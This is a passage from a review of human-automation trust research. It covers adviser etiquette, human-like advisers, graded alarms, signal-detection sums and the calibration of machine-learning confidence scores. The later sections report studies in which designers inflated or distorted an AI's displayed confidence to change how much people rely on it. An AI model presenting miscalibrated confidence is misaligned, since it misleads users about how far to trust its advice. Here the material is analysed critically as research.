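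In their experiment, 16 people, some of them pilots, flew a simulator and diagnosed engine faults with the help of text messages from an automated adviser. The adviser was right about either 6 or 8 of every 10 faults. The patient version gave a five-second warning before each message, sent no message if the person was already making the check it was about to suggest, and waited for them to finish before suggesting another. The impatient version interrupted without warning and urged the next check too early.

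Participants diagnosed more faults correctly with the patient adviser and rated it as more trustworthy, at both levels of reliability. They made almost as many correct diagnoses with the patient adviser at 60% reliability as with the impatient one at 80%.

The manners in this experiment changed more than the adviser's tone, because redundant messages take up attention that a busy person needs for the diagnosis. Parasuraman and Miller tried to rule out this distraction with a control group, who got general reminders to check the engines. Whether these reminders interrupted people made no significant difference to diagnosis or trust, so Parasuraman and Miller concluded that rudeness had harmed both. But the control group had only four people, and a general reminder is easier to ignore than a specific instruction. The experiment also counted correct diagnoses, which does not show how often people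 followed the adviser when it was wrong.

Twenty years later, *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024) reported that bad etiquette made people rely on automation *more* and increased automation bias. The experiment again used automation that was 60% or 80% reliable. Bad etiquette improved performance when the automation chose an action and was 80% reliable, but it also raised workload and lowered people's confidence in themselves. Operators who felt hurried and unsure may have followed the pushy aid more often without thinking any better of it.

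### A car with a name and a voice

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, predicted that people would trust a machine's competence more if it seemed to have a mind. They put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, and a second had a car that could steer and control its own speed. A third had the same self-driving car, but it was called Iris, referred to as female and given a recorded human voice. The recording used nearly the same script that the experimenter read aloud to the second group.

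People rated Iris as more able to sense, anticipate and plan than the nameless self-driving car (d = 0.65, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations). But the two groups did not differ significantly on the eight questions about trust (p = .14).

The clearer difference was in how people reacted when another car hit theirs, in a crash the researchers had made almost impossible to avoid. The researchers combined the change in heart rate with how startled people looked on video, and counted calm as trust. By this measure, people trusted Iris more than the nameless car (d = 0.68). Pooling the ratings with the physical reactions also showed more trust in Iris (d = 0.48, p = .02).

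Calm in a crash probably does not measure trust in the car. People in the ordinary car were about as calm as people in the nameless self-driving car but reported much less trust. The voice also came from different sources, the car for one group and an experimenter for the other. The analysis of trust did not include how often people handed over the controls, so the experiment gives little evidence about reliance.

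Waytz and colleagues also tested their proposed mechanism statistically and found that the perception of a mind accounted for the link between type of car and trust. But this test included the ordinary car. To measure perceived mind, participants rated, among other things, how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route. A self-driving car is better at such things than an ordinary one, and people have good reason to trust its driving more. The test therefore mixes a real difference in capability with the effect of a name and a voice.

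In the interview *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2*, Epley said that the research came out of a grant with General Motors and that carmakers wanted to know whether people would be willing to hand over the driving. Their question was about how to raise trust rather than how to calibrate it.

### Human-like advisers that get worse

A human-like appearance might matter more after a machine starts making mistakes. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) ran three experiments in which people took advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. All three advisers gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less with the more human-like advisers, especially when people were more uncertain. When the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, these differences largely disappeared.

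de Visser and colleagues called this "trust resilience", which sounds like a good thing. It is useful if an aid has a brief bad spell and recovers. If the aid has permanently become worse, an operator whose trust holds up is worse calibrated than one whose trust falls.

One possible explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but expect humans to make mistakes, so a computer's error surprises them more. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, who studied it with a simulated X-ray task, note that more recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for it.

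*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) mostly failed to replicate the resilience result. In the study, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess they got a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, then made a final choice. Each adviser's reliability fell in steps from 100% to zero. Trust fell in somewhat different ways for different advisers, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient. Every participant worked with all four, and someone who has seen one adviser become unreliable may expect the same of the next. This could have hidden some resilience, so the study weakens the original claim but doesn't disprove it.

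### Robots and simulated killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested the effect of a robot's human-likeness when its advice was random. Participants imagined operating an armed drone. They saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant chose again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

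The first experiment compared a physically present, life-sized humanoid robot with a projection of it at the same height. When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and its physical presence made no detectable difference to how often they did so. They rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 out of 5 against 3.86 for the projection.

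In the second experiment, 423 people worked online with one of three machines:

| Machine | Changes of identification after it disagreed |
|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke, gestured and reacted to choices | 67.9% |
| Plain machine with a camera and the same speech | 68.9% |
| Same plain machine, reacting to nothing and advising by text | 65.1% |

The humanoid body added nothing here. Speech that reacted to people's choices may have added about three percentage points. Holbrook and colleagues found this difference statistically significant but small. People rated all three machines about equally intelligent.

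Disagreement itself had a much larger effect. In the second experiment, participants' first answers were right 65.0% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 41.3% when the machine disagreed. Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and the advice was random, so it did not deserve to be followed. But following it was less foolish from the participants' point of view. They were unsure of what they had seen, with an average confidence of about 56 out of 100, they thought the machine was better at the task than they were, and they had no feedback that could have shown them otherwise. No group got the same random advice from a human, so the experiment can't show that people defer more to machines than to each other.

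In both experiments, participants who considered the machine more intelligent deferred to it more often. This fits the idea that people follow machines that seem competent. But participants rated its intelligence after the task, so having changed their answers on its advice may have led them to rate it higher. The machines' appearance barely affected these ratings, so the result gives little support to the idea that a human-like body influences people by making a machine seem intelligent.

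### Faces that change nothing

Null results are common in this field. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005 on automation with human-like faces. Having a face explained about 2% of the variation both in what people said about the automation and in what they did. Making the face more realistic explained 1% of the variation in ratings and had no corresponding effect on behavior. The paper also lists later null results for reliance or attention with a bomb disposal robot, a drone that looked for potholes and an industrial robot. In an investment game, people preferred robots with more realistic faces but did not entrust more money to them.

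Other studies found similar results. In an air traffic simulation reported in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, making an automated partner more human-like did not significantly affect trust, measured by whether people accepted its recommendations. In two experiments for *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. Whether the robot looked human, mechanical or something in between did not affect how much the statement misled them.

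Ratings and behavior can even move in opposite directions. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review, describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw the opinions of fictional participants. The opinions were presented in a text box, beside a stick figure, or by an animated character with facial expressions. Students rated the animated character as the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the opinions in the text box. The review also warns that some studies compared a more human-like agent with a less attractive one, or changed the medium along with the appearance.

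Carter and colleagues' own experiment separated a human-like voice from the information it can carry. Ninety-eight students identified ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a program called SAM, and the analysis included 93 of them. SAM's advice was correct for 50% of the ships for every student. Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot and others as a camera lens. SAM spoke in a monotone, with a natural rise and fall in pitch that came at random, or with a pitch that rose, as in a question, on whichever part of the advice was wrong.

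| SAM's voice | Rated trust (out of 7) | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Random inflection | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Meaningful inflection | 5.39 | 4.54 |

Students found the randomly inflected voice more human than the monotone, but it did not help them tell SAM's good advice from its bad advice. The meaningful inflection more than doubled their sensitivity. It also raised rated trust above the level for the monotone, although SAM was no more reliable. (Even the monotone group did fairly well, because SAM was always right in clear weather and always wrong in fog, and the students knew that it struggled in poor visibility.)

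The robot's face had no detectable effect on trust or sensitivity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because students who saw the robot did not rate SAM as more human-like than students who saw the lens did. People rated the robot as more human only in a small follow-up survey that showed them both pictures.

The meaningful voice was also a more reliable sign of errors than any real system's voice is likely to be. It rose on every error and only on errors, and students had practised recognising it before they began, so they could tell which half of SAM's advice to reject.

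## Showing operators how certain the machine is (2006 to 2024)

Software that could flag all its own errors, as SAM did, could also avoid most of them. But many real systems can estimate how likely each piece of advice is to be correct, and designers can show that estimate to operators.

Engineers first applied the idea to alarms. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has at least one level between off and on, such as an amber light for possible danger. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested a four-level version on people tracking a target while watching a numerical display for a signal. They reported that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that graded alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their workload. But the study had only four participants, and the graded alarm beat an ordinary on-off alarm only when the workload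 was high.

### Confidence updated during the flight

Sarter had earlier found that wrong commands about ice did more harm than wrong status messages. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect ice and respond to it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the other half saw a graph of its confidence, which changed from case to case.

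The pilots with the confidence graph had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

It also encouraged pilots to reject all low-confidence advice, which they commonly reported doing even though some of it was correct. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), which compares its own experiment with this one, reports that the network was right in 89% of high-confidence cases but only 25% of low-confidence cases. If there were just two possible diagnoses, a pilot who always did the opposite of the low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time. Rejecting all low-confidence advice was wasteful only for pilots who could tell from other evidence, such as the way the aircraft shook, which quarter of it was correct.

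These figures help explain why the graph was so useful. A low reading meant the advice was probably wrong, so the best response changed from following it to rejecting it. If the low-confidence advice had been right 60% of the time, a pilot with no other information should have followed all the advice, whatever the graph showed.

### Red lights and amber lights

Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) had 60 people act as operators in a simulated chemical plant. Participants earned 1.5 points for each correct order of chemicals. Meanwhile, an automatic monitor tested a container of the finished product every eight seconds, and participants decided whether to repair it. They lost two points each time they repaired a good container or passed a faulty one. About 30 of the 100 containers were faulty.

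Half the participants had an ordinary alarm, which showed a red light for 68 of the containers. The others had a graded alarm, which also flagged 68 containers but showed red for only 16, of which 14 were faulty. For the other 52, it showed amber and a message that the molecular weight was "possibly too high". Half of each group could also open a picture of the raw data, from which they could tell for certain whether the container was faulty.

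| | Ordinary alarm | Graded alarm, red | Graded alarm, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed, when people could not check | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Obeyed without checking, when they could check | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked, when they could check | 92% | 37% | 92% |

Without the raw data, people made fewer wrong decisions with the graded alarm. With the raw data, both groups made equally few, but people with the graded alarm completed more orders because they didn't stop to check every red light.

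People rated the graded alarm as more trustworthy, although it reacted to just as many containers. Yet when they could not check the containers, they obeyed only 47% of its alerts, compared with 67% for the ordinary alarm. Wiczorek and Manzey had expected the higher ratings because a red light over a good container is plainly an error, while an amber light is not. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from amber warnings being hard to prove wrong.

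The same laboratory later tested four alarm systems on 60 students who could not check the alerts. Two were ordinary alarms. One was right in 43% of its alerts, and the other, which went off only when a fault was fairly likely, was right in 69%. The fewest faults slipped through with the stricter alarm, which missed more faults itself but was ignored less. Compared with the less strict alarm, a four-level alarm also helped students tell faulty containers from good ones, but a three-level alarm gave no reliable improvement. An ordinary alarm that raises fewer weak alerts may therefore provide some of the benefit of a graded one.

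Other tests found no benefit, including an experiment on cockpit traffic alerts by Wickens and Colcombe (2007), *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Wiczorek and Manzey objected that the alert levels in that experiment reflected the distance between aircraft rather than the likelihood of a conflict.

### When to obey an unlikely alarm

Whether people were wrong to ignore 69% of the amber lights depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability of danger when an alarm goes off. An operator who acts pays for a false alarm with probability 1 − p. An operator who does nothing pays for a miss with probability p. Acting is cheaper on average when

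p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which is the same as

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The operator should therefore obey an alarm with a 30% chance of being true, even though it is probably false. The table shows the total harm from three ways of handling 100 such alarms, counting each false alarm as one unit.

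| Response to 100 alarms at 30% | A miss costs 1 | A miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey all of them | 70 | 70 |
| Obey 30 at random | 42 | 210 |
| Ignore all of them | 30 | 270 |

The middle row is never the best choice, because if the operator can't tell the alarms apart, the right response to one is the right response to all of them. But people often do something close to the middle row, a habit psychologists call probability matching.

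In the chemical plant, people lost two points for either kind of error, so they should have obeyed a warning only if it was more than 50% likely to be true. They obeyed the red lights, as they should have. At most 16 of the 52 amber lights were true, about 31%, so people who could not check should have ignored them all, but they obeyed 31% of them. In a real plant, a missed fault might cost nine times as much as a needless repair. People should then obey every amber light, and obeying only 31% would be too few.

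People came closer to the best policy when they could check. Checking is worthwhile if the time it takes would earn fewer points than guessing loses on average. Ignoring an amber light lost about 0.6 points on average, and obeying a red one lost 0.25. If someone could have earned 0.4 points by ordering in the time a check took, checking would have been worthwhile for amber but not for red. People did check amber lights far more often than red ones.

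*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) found something like probability matching even when people had their own evidence. Forty-one students saw simulated radar images for one second each and had to say whether there was a hidden target. An aid then gave its confidence that there was one as 75%, 50% or 25%, and these figures were accurate. When the images were clear, students reported a target in 77%, 52% and 34% of cases, respectively.

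As the aid's stated confidence rose from 25% to 75%, students' false alarms rose from 26% to 63% of the images without a target. Spain and Bliss treated this as a drawback of showing confidence and compared it to automation bias. But if misses and false alarms are equally serious, the students should have followed the aid more. The published averages imply that they got about 17 out of 24 answers right at both 25% and 75% confidence. They would have got 18 right by always answering "no target" at 25% and "target" at 75%. Their own judgment of the images was not very accurate, since they got only about 15 right when the aid's stated confidence was 50%.

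The students also responded to a claim about the aid's quality. Some read that it was an advanced system with superior test scores, and others read that the same aid was obsolete. With poor images and 75% confidence, they reported about 20 targets out of 24 with the "advanced" aid and 18 with the "obsolete" one.

To use the threshold, an operator needs to know how likely danger is when an alarm sounds. Manufacturers may instead quote the share of dangers that the alarm detects. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that raises an alarm for 95% of bags with a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags without one. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then 10,000 bags produce 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of alarms are true.

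Du and colleagues tested three ways of describing an alarm's accuracy on 60 people who steered simulated drones while looking for threats in photographs. Some saw how often the alarm was right overall, and others saw how likely a threat was after an alarm and after silence. Both groups relied on the alarm more appropriately, and scored higher, than people who saw the share of threats it detected and the share of safe scenes in which it stayed silent.

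Du and colleagues add that, leaving aside how bad each error is, the airport officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. But the officer doesn't know which 16. If missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as a needless search, the officer should check all 100.

All these sums assume that the stated probability is accurate, which is often untrue of confidence scores from machine-learning systems.

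### Ratings, odds and percentages

An aid could convey more than two levels of alarm by giving its exact confidence, which people could weigh against what they see. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested this in three experiments with 40, 37 and 36 people, who judged whether speckled images were mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid that was 93% reliable gave its answer first. In the first and third experiments, it added a number, as in "Orange 2.14", and people knew that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the second, it gave only the colour.

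The aid improved people's sensitivity (their ability to tell blue images from orange ones) by 0.48 and 0.58 with the numbers and by 0.55 without them. In all three experiments, people were right about 90% of the time with the aid and about 84% without it. If they had always copied its answers, they would have been right 93% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with several mathematical models of how a person might combine two opinions. People's sensitivity was closest to that predicted by a model in which a person who disagrees with the aid gives way at random 93% of the time, which is probability matching again. However, people leaned towards the aid's answer much less than this model predicted, and less than they should have.

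*No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) tested whether people would do better with something easier to understand than a bare number like 2.14. Bartlett and McCarley repeated the task with raw numbers, odds such as 39:1 and percentages, then with words alone and words combined with a spatial display. Performance was similar in every format, and still well below the ideal.

However, the numbers could have improved accuracy only slightly. By a rough calculation from the published models, an ideal user of the plain colour advice would have been right about 95% of the time, and an ideal user of the numbers between 96% and 97%. The numbers could have raised sensitivity by at most about 0.3. Given its uncertainty, the difference between the first two experiments is compatible with an advantage as large as 0.27 for the numbers, so the comparison only just rules out perfect use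 of them. It gives better evidence that people make less than ideal use of even simple advice, a problem that more precise confidence levels don't solve.

In another study for her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) set the aid's reliability at 60%, 85% or 96%. People came closest to ideal performance with the 60% aid, but the best way to use an aid that poor is to ignore it, so this result does not show skill.

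### Certainty compared with reasons

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested confidence labels and transparency in the same experiment. Their 131 students each completed 200 missions in nearly the same task that Gegoff and colleagues had used. In each mission, students had 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, each with a stated importance, and allow for conditions such as rain on the route. An aid that was right 75% of the time recommended one vehicle. After each mission, students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

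For 67 of the students, the aid labelled half its recommendations "highly confident" and the other half "somewhat confident". The students knew that the labels meant 90% and 60%, and these figures were accurate. The other 64 students saw no labels.

Every student did half the missions with low transparency, seeing only how much weight the aid gave each factor. In the other half, with high transparency, they also saw bar graphs of the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had left out rain, the graph had no rain symbol.

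| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Sensitivity, d′ | Rated trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, low transparency | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| No labels, high transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | 2.58 |
| Labels, low transparency | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | 2.52 |
| Labels, high transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | 2.62 |

Adding labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But the students did pay attention to them.

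| Label on the advice | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | Response bias, c | Time for correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 | 12.0 s |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 | 10.3 s |

When the label was "somewhat confident", students rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice. They became more sceptical but no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice.

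Signal detection theory shows how this can happen. With a d′ of 1.8, an operator whose cut-off is c = −0.2 accepts 86% of the correct advice and rejects 76% of the wrong advice. If the operator relaxes the cut-off to −0.5, they accept 92% of the correct advice and reject 66% of the wrong advice. Both pairs of figures are close to what the students did. The operator's impressions of the advice, and therefore d′, stay the same.

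Moving the cut-off is still the right response to an accurate label. If both errors cost the same and p is the share of advice that is correct, the best cut-off is

c = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / d′

With a d′ of 1.8, this gives about −0.2 for advice that is right 60% of the time and −1.2 for advice that is right 90% of the time. The students trusted the "somewhat confident" advice almost exactly as much as they should have, but trusted the "highly confident" advice far too little. They made about 44 right decisions for every 50 "highly confident" recommendations, and would have made 45 by accepting them all.

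The students would have gained little even if they had used the labels perfectly. With a d′ of 2, an operator with ideal cut-offs makes about 89 right decisions in 100 missions with the labels and 87 without them. Advice with either label was more likely right than wrong, whereas low-confidence advice in the icing study was probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest another reason why graded alarms helped and these labels did not. People in the alarm studies had a second task and less time to verify advice, while these students could give each recommendation their full attention.

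Averaged over students with and without labels, high transparency raised sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15, made correct decisions about a second faster, lowered workload and raised rated trust from 2.41 to 2.60. Students could find a particular mistake by comparing the graph with the map, whereas a label shows only how often advice of that kind is correct.

But the improvement came almost entirely from students accepting more correct advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice, with or without the graphs. If accepting wrong advice is the dangerous mistake, as it might be with a real weapon or drug, this improvement is worth very little. Tatasciore and colleagues had hoped that a "somewhat confident" label would make students look at the graphs more closely. It apparently didn't, since students rejected 75% of the wrong advice with that label under high transparency and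 74% under low transparency.

The experiment's design also favoured transparency, because every wrong recommendation left a visible error in the graph. A real system's explanation may not reveal where its reasoning went wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which more transparency made people follow wrong advice more often and reduced their sensitivity.

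Transparency raised rated trust by a statistically significant 0.19 points. Students with labels rated their trust in the aid 0.13 points higher than students without them, but this difference was not significant. These results don't clearly show that transparency affects trust more than labels do, because small effects of transparency were easier to detect. Every student used both levels of transparency, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves, but they could compare labels only between different groups of students. Given how much students differed from one another, the true effect of the labels on trust could be anything from a drop of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.4.

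## Confidence scores from machine-learning systems (2020 to 2026)

The confidence labels in Tatasciore's experiment were accurate because the researchers had decided in advance which advice would be wrong. A machine-learning system has to estimate its own chance of error, and its estimates can be far off. At first, researchers mostly tested whether accurate estimates help people. Later they also deliberately distorted the estimates to see how people respond when a system's stated confidence doesn't match how often it is correct.

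### Where a score comes from

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a category, such as "rain" or "no rain". A neural network does this by computing a raw number for each category and converting these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. The category with the largest share becomes the answer, and its share becomes the confidence score. With two categories, the score depends only on the gap z between the two raw numbers:

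score = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A gap of 2.2 gives a score of 90%, and a gap of 0.4 gives 60%.

This calculation does not ensure that 90% of the answers scored at 90% will be right. Training pushes a network to give higher and higher scores to the right answers in examples it has already seen, so its scores on new cases are often too high.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the cases into groups with similar scores, find the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

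ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share correct in group m − average score in group m|

Here n is the number of cases and n_m is the number in group m. Suppose a classifier marks 100 cases as 90% sure and gets 70 of them right, then marks another 100 as 60% sure and gets 60 right. Its calibration error is

0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

Engineers can adjust the scores without retraining the network. One method, temperature scaling, divides every raw gap by the same number. Dividing by 2.6 would bring the 90% scores in the example down to the correct 70%, but it would also lower the accurate 60% scores to 54%. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as the original score rises, so it could turn 90% into 70% and leave 60% unchanged. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used isotonic regression on a network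 that predicted rain in Australia. The calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.008, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score useful. The classifier in the example is right in 130 of 200 cases. If it gave every case a confidence score of 65%, its calibration error would be zero, but operators could no longer use the score to tell which answers to doubt.

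### Accurate scores, mixed results

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to guess whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After each of 40 guesses, participants could keep their own answer or take the AI's. Half the participants also saw accurate figures for how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

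In a study by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence scores took its answer more often when the score was above 80%, while people who saw no scores took it about equally often whether the hidden score was high or low. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, although they measured reliance. The scores did not detectably improve people's final decisions.

The reason is probably that the AI was better at the task than people were. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 65% for people, and it was more accurate on average even when it was least confident. Someone who went only by the confidence score would therefore have done best to take the AI's answer every time. When the AI was very confident, people had usually given the same answer already.

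In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. In one task, groups of about 100 people judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer with its confidence score 89%. People with the AI also did better than either alone on book reviews and law school admission questions. Adding explanations to the scores brought no further improvement.

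Every group that got the AI's answer also saw its score, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the score. Unlike the income scores, though, the beer-review scores helped identify cases that people might judge better than the AI. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews with the highest scores (96%) but only 18 of the other 25 (72%), which is worse than people's overall average.

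How much a confidence score can add depends on whether people struggle with the same reviews as the AI. The table compares two possibilities, using the AI's real figures and people's real average of 82%. The split of that average between the two halves is invented.

| | People find both halves equally hard | People find the AI's weaker half harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high-score half / low-score half | 96% / 72% | 96% / 72% |
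| People alone, same halves | 82% / 82% | 90% / 74% |
| Always following the AI | 84% | 84% |
| Following it only on the high-score half | 89% | 85% |

The score adds five points in the first case and one point in the second. It added nothing in the income task, because people never did better than the AI.

Some participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues used the confidence score to decide when to distrust the AI. In a sample of 409 written comments on how they had used the AI, 90 mentioned its confidence, and 24 described a cut-off below which they distrusted it. Most cut-offs were between 80% and 100%, though one was 65%.

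Papantonis and Belle (*Why not both?*, 2025) reused the income task with 112 people and raised the threshold to $100,000 to allow for inflation. They chose cases that covered every combination of human and AI confidence, with people and the AI each confident about half of the cases. Accuracy rose mainly where people were unsure and the AI was confident.

Papantonis and Belle's comparison between groups only weakly supports their conclusion that confidence scores are enough to improve accuracy. People who saw scores improved on their first answers, but people who saw only the AI's answers improved more on average. Two further groups saw the AI's success rate for each income category as well, and one of these also got explanations. Neither improved significantly overall, perhaps because both had started out more accurate.

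The explanations helped people predict the AI's answers and identify which facts affected them. They also seem to have changed how people used the score. People who saw the score alone said they relied on the AI 19% more when it was confident than when it was not. People given more information said they relied on it almost equally in both cases.

### Exaggerating the score

Accurate scores can also fail because people misread them. According to prospect theory, a model of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, a designer who wants them to act on 80% might display 90%.

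Nizri and colleagues tested adjusted confidence scores with 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who decided on loans. Correcting an overconfident network's scores had little effect on how closely people's decisions followed them, but exaggerating the corrected scores made people follow them more closely. Neither change affected how much people said they trusted the system.

This is modest evidence for exaggerating confidence scores, because decisions can follow a score more closely without getting better, and a wider range of scores can by itself raise the correlation. It also doesn't show that people never care about calibration, since the original scores were off by only about nine points for rain and six for loans, and each version had 30 or 35 users.

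Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, measured whether people's answers improved. Their four tasks included assigning paintings to periods and spotting sarcasm. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence scores were fairly accurate. The researchers used the choices of 246 people to build a statistical model of how people revise an answer after seeing advice. They used the model to search for a distortion of the scores that would make final answers more accurate. The best distortion made the advice look more confident and never changed which answer it recommended.

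New participants then got either the original scores or the inflated ones. The inflated scores led to more accurate answers in nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the inflated scores raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for photographs of cities.

Inflating the confidence shown with the advice helped because people had been too reluctant to take good advice. In the original data, people dated 64% of the paintings correctly alone and 76% with advice that was right 90% of the time. Making the advice look more certain led them to agree with it more. This change in response bias, the general readiness to agree, helps when the adviser is much more accurate than the person. The benefit was largest in the two tasks with the most accurate advice.

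The participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the scores were inflated. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI could mislead users and say their method is not suitable for practical use.

### Too much and too little confidence

Exaggerated confidence should be more dangerous when an AI is less accurate. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort blurred photographs into 16 categories with the help of one of three classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. About half the participants saw only the classifier's top choice. The rest saw all 16 categories shaded green, with darker shades for greater confidence.

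Showing confidence scores raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no significant difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise get 70% right would get about 73% right with the best classifier and 64% with the worst.

Showing confidence also made people change their answers less often with the best classifier, yet they became more accurate, which suggests that they chose better when to switch. People with the worst classifier changed their answers more often when they saw its confidence, and followed poor advice.

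The least accurate classifier also had the highest calibration error, so the researchers say they can't separate the effect of low accuracy from that of misleading scores. The display with confidence scores also suggested several possible answers, while the plain version suggested only one. A poor classifier's second and third guesses may have led people to abandon a correct initial answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's stated confidence while keeping its accuracy fixed. Their 126 participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. People working alone were right about 65% of the time.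 Participants practised on ten photographs, rated the AI, then judged 30 more, and never learned which answers were correct.

| | 60% (underconfident) | 70% (accurate) | 80% (overconfident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Rate of misuse (following wrong advice) | 30% | 28% | 41% |
| Rate of disuse (rejecting correct advice) | 83% | 73% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy over first answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

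People lost about 45% of the benefit of an accurate confidence score when the AI's confidence was understated by ten points, and about 39% when it was overstated by ten points. But people shown accurate, understated and overstated scores did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI's predictions, its scores or its overall capability, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed these losses.

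Only 12 of the 42 people with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident, and only 11 of the 42 with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Most thought their AI's confidence was about right.

People had much more to gain from agreeing with the AI in the painting task than in the city task, which helps explain why this result seems to contradict Vodrahalli and colleagues. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time and people 64%, so almost any extra agreement was likely to help. In the city task, the AI was only about five percentage points more accurate than people. People who saw accurate scores in that task did better than the AI alone, so they were already rejecting some of its errors. Inflated scores made them accept more of those errors.

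Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people to see whether a warning would help. Before the practice round, they told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or accurate. After each practice photograph, they told people whether their answer had been right, and at the end they told them how accurate the AI had been. About three quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem.

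The warning reduced misuse of the overconfident AI from 41% to 32% but raised disuse from 73% to 80%, so people's accuracy improved no more than before. The warning did not significantly change what people did with the underconfident AI.

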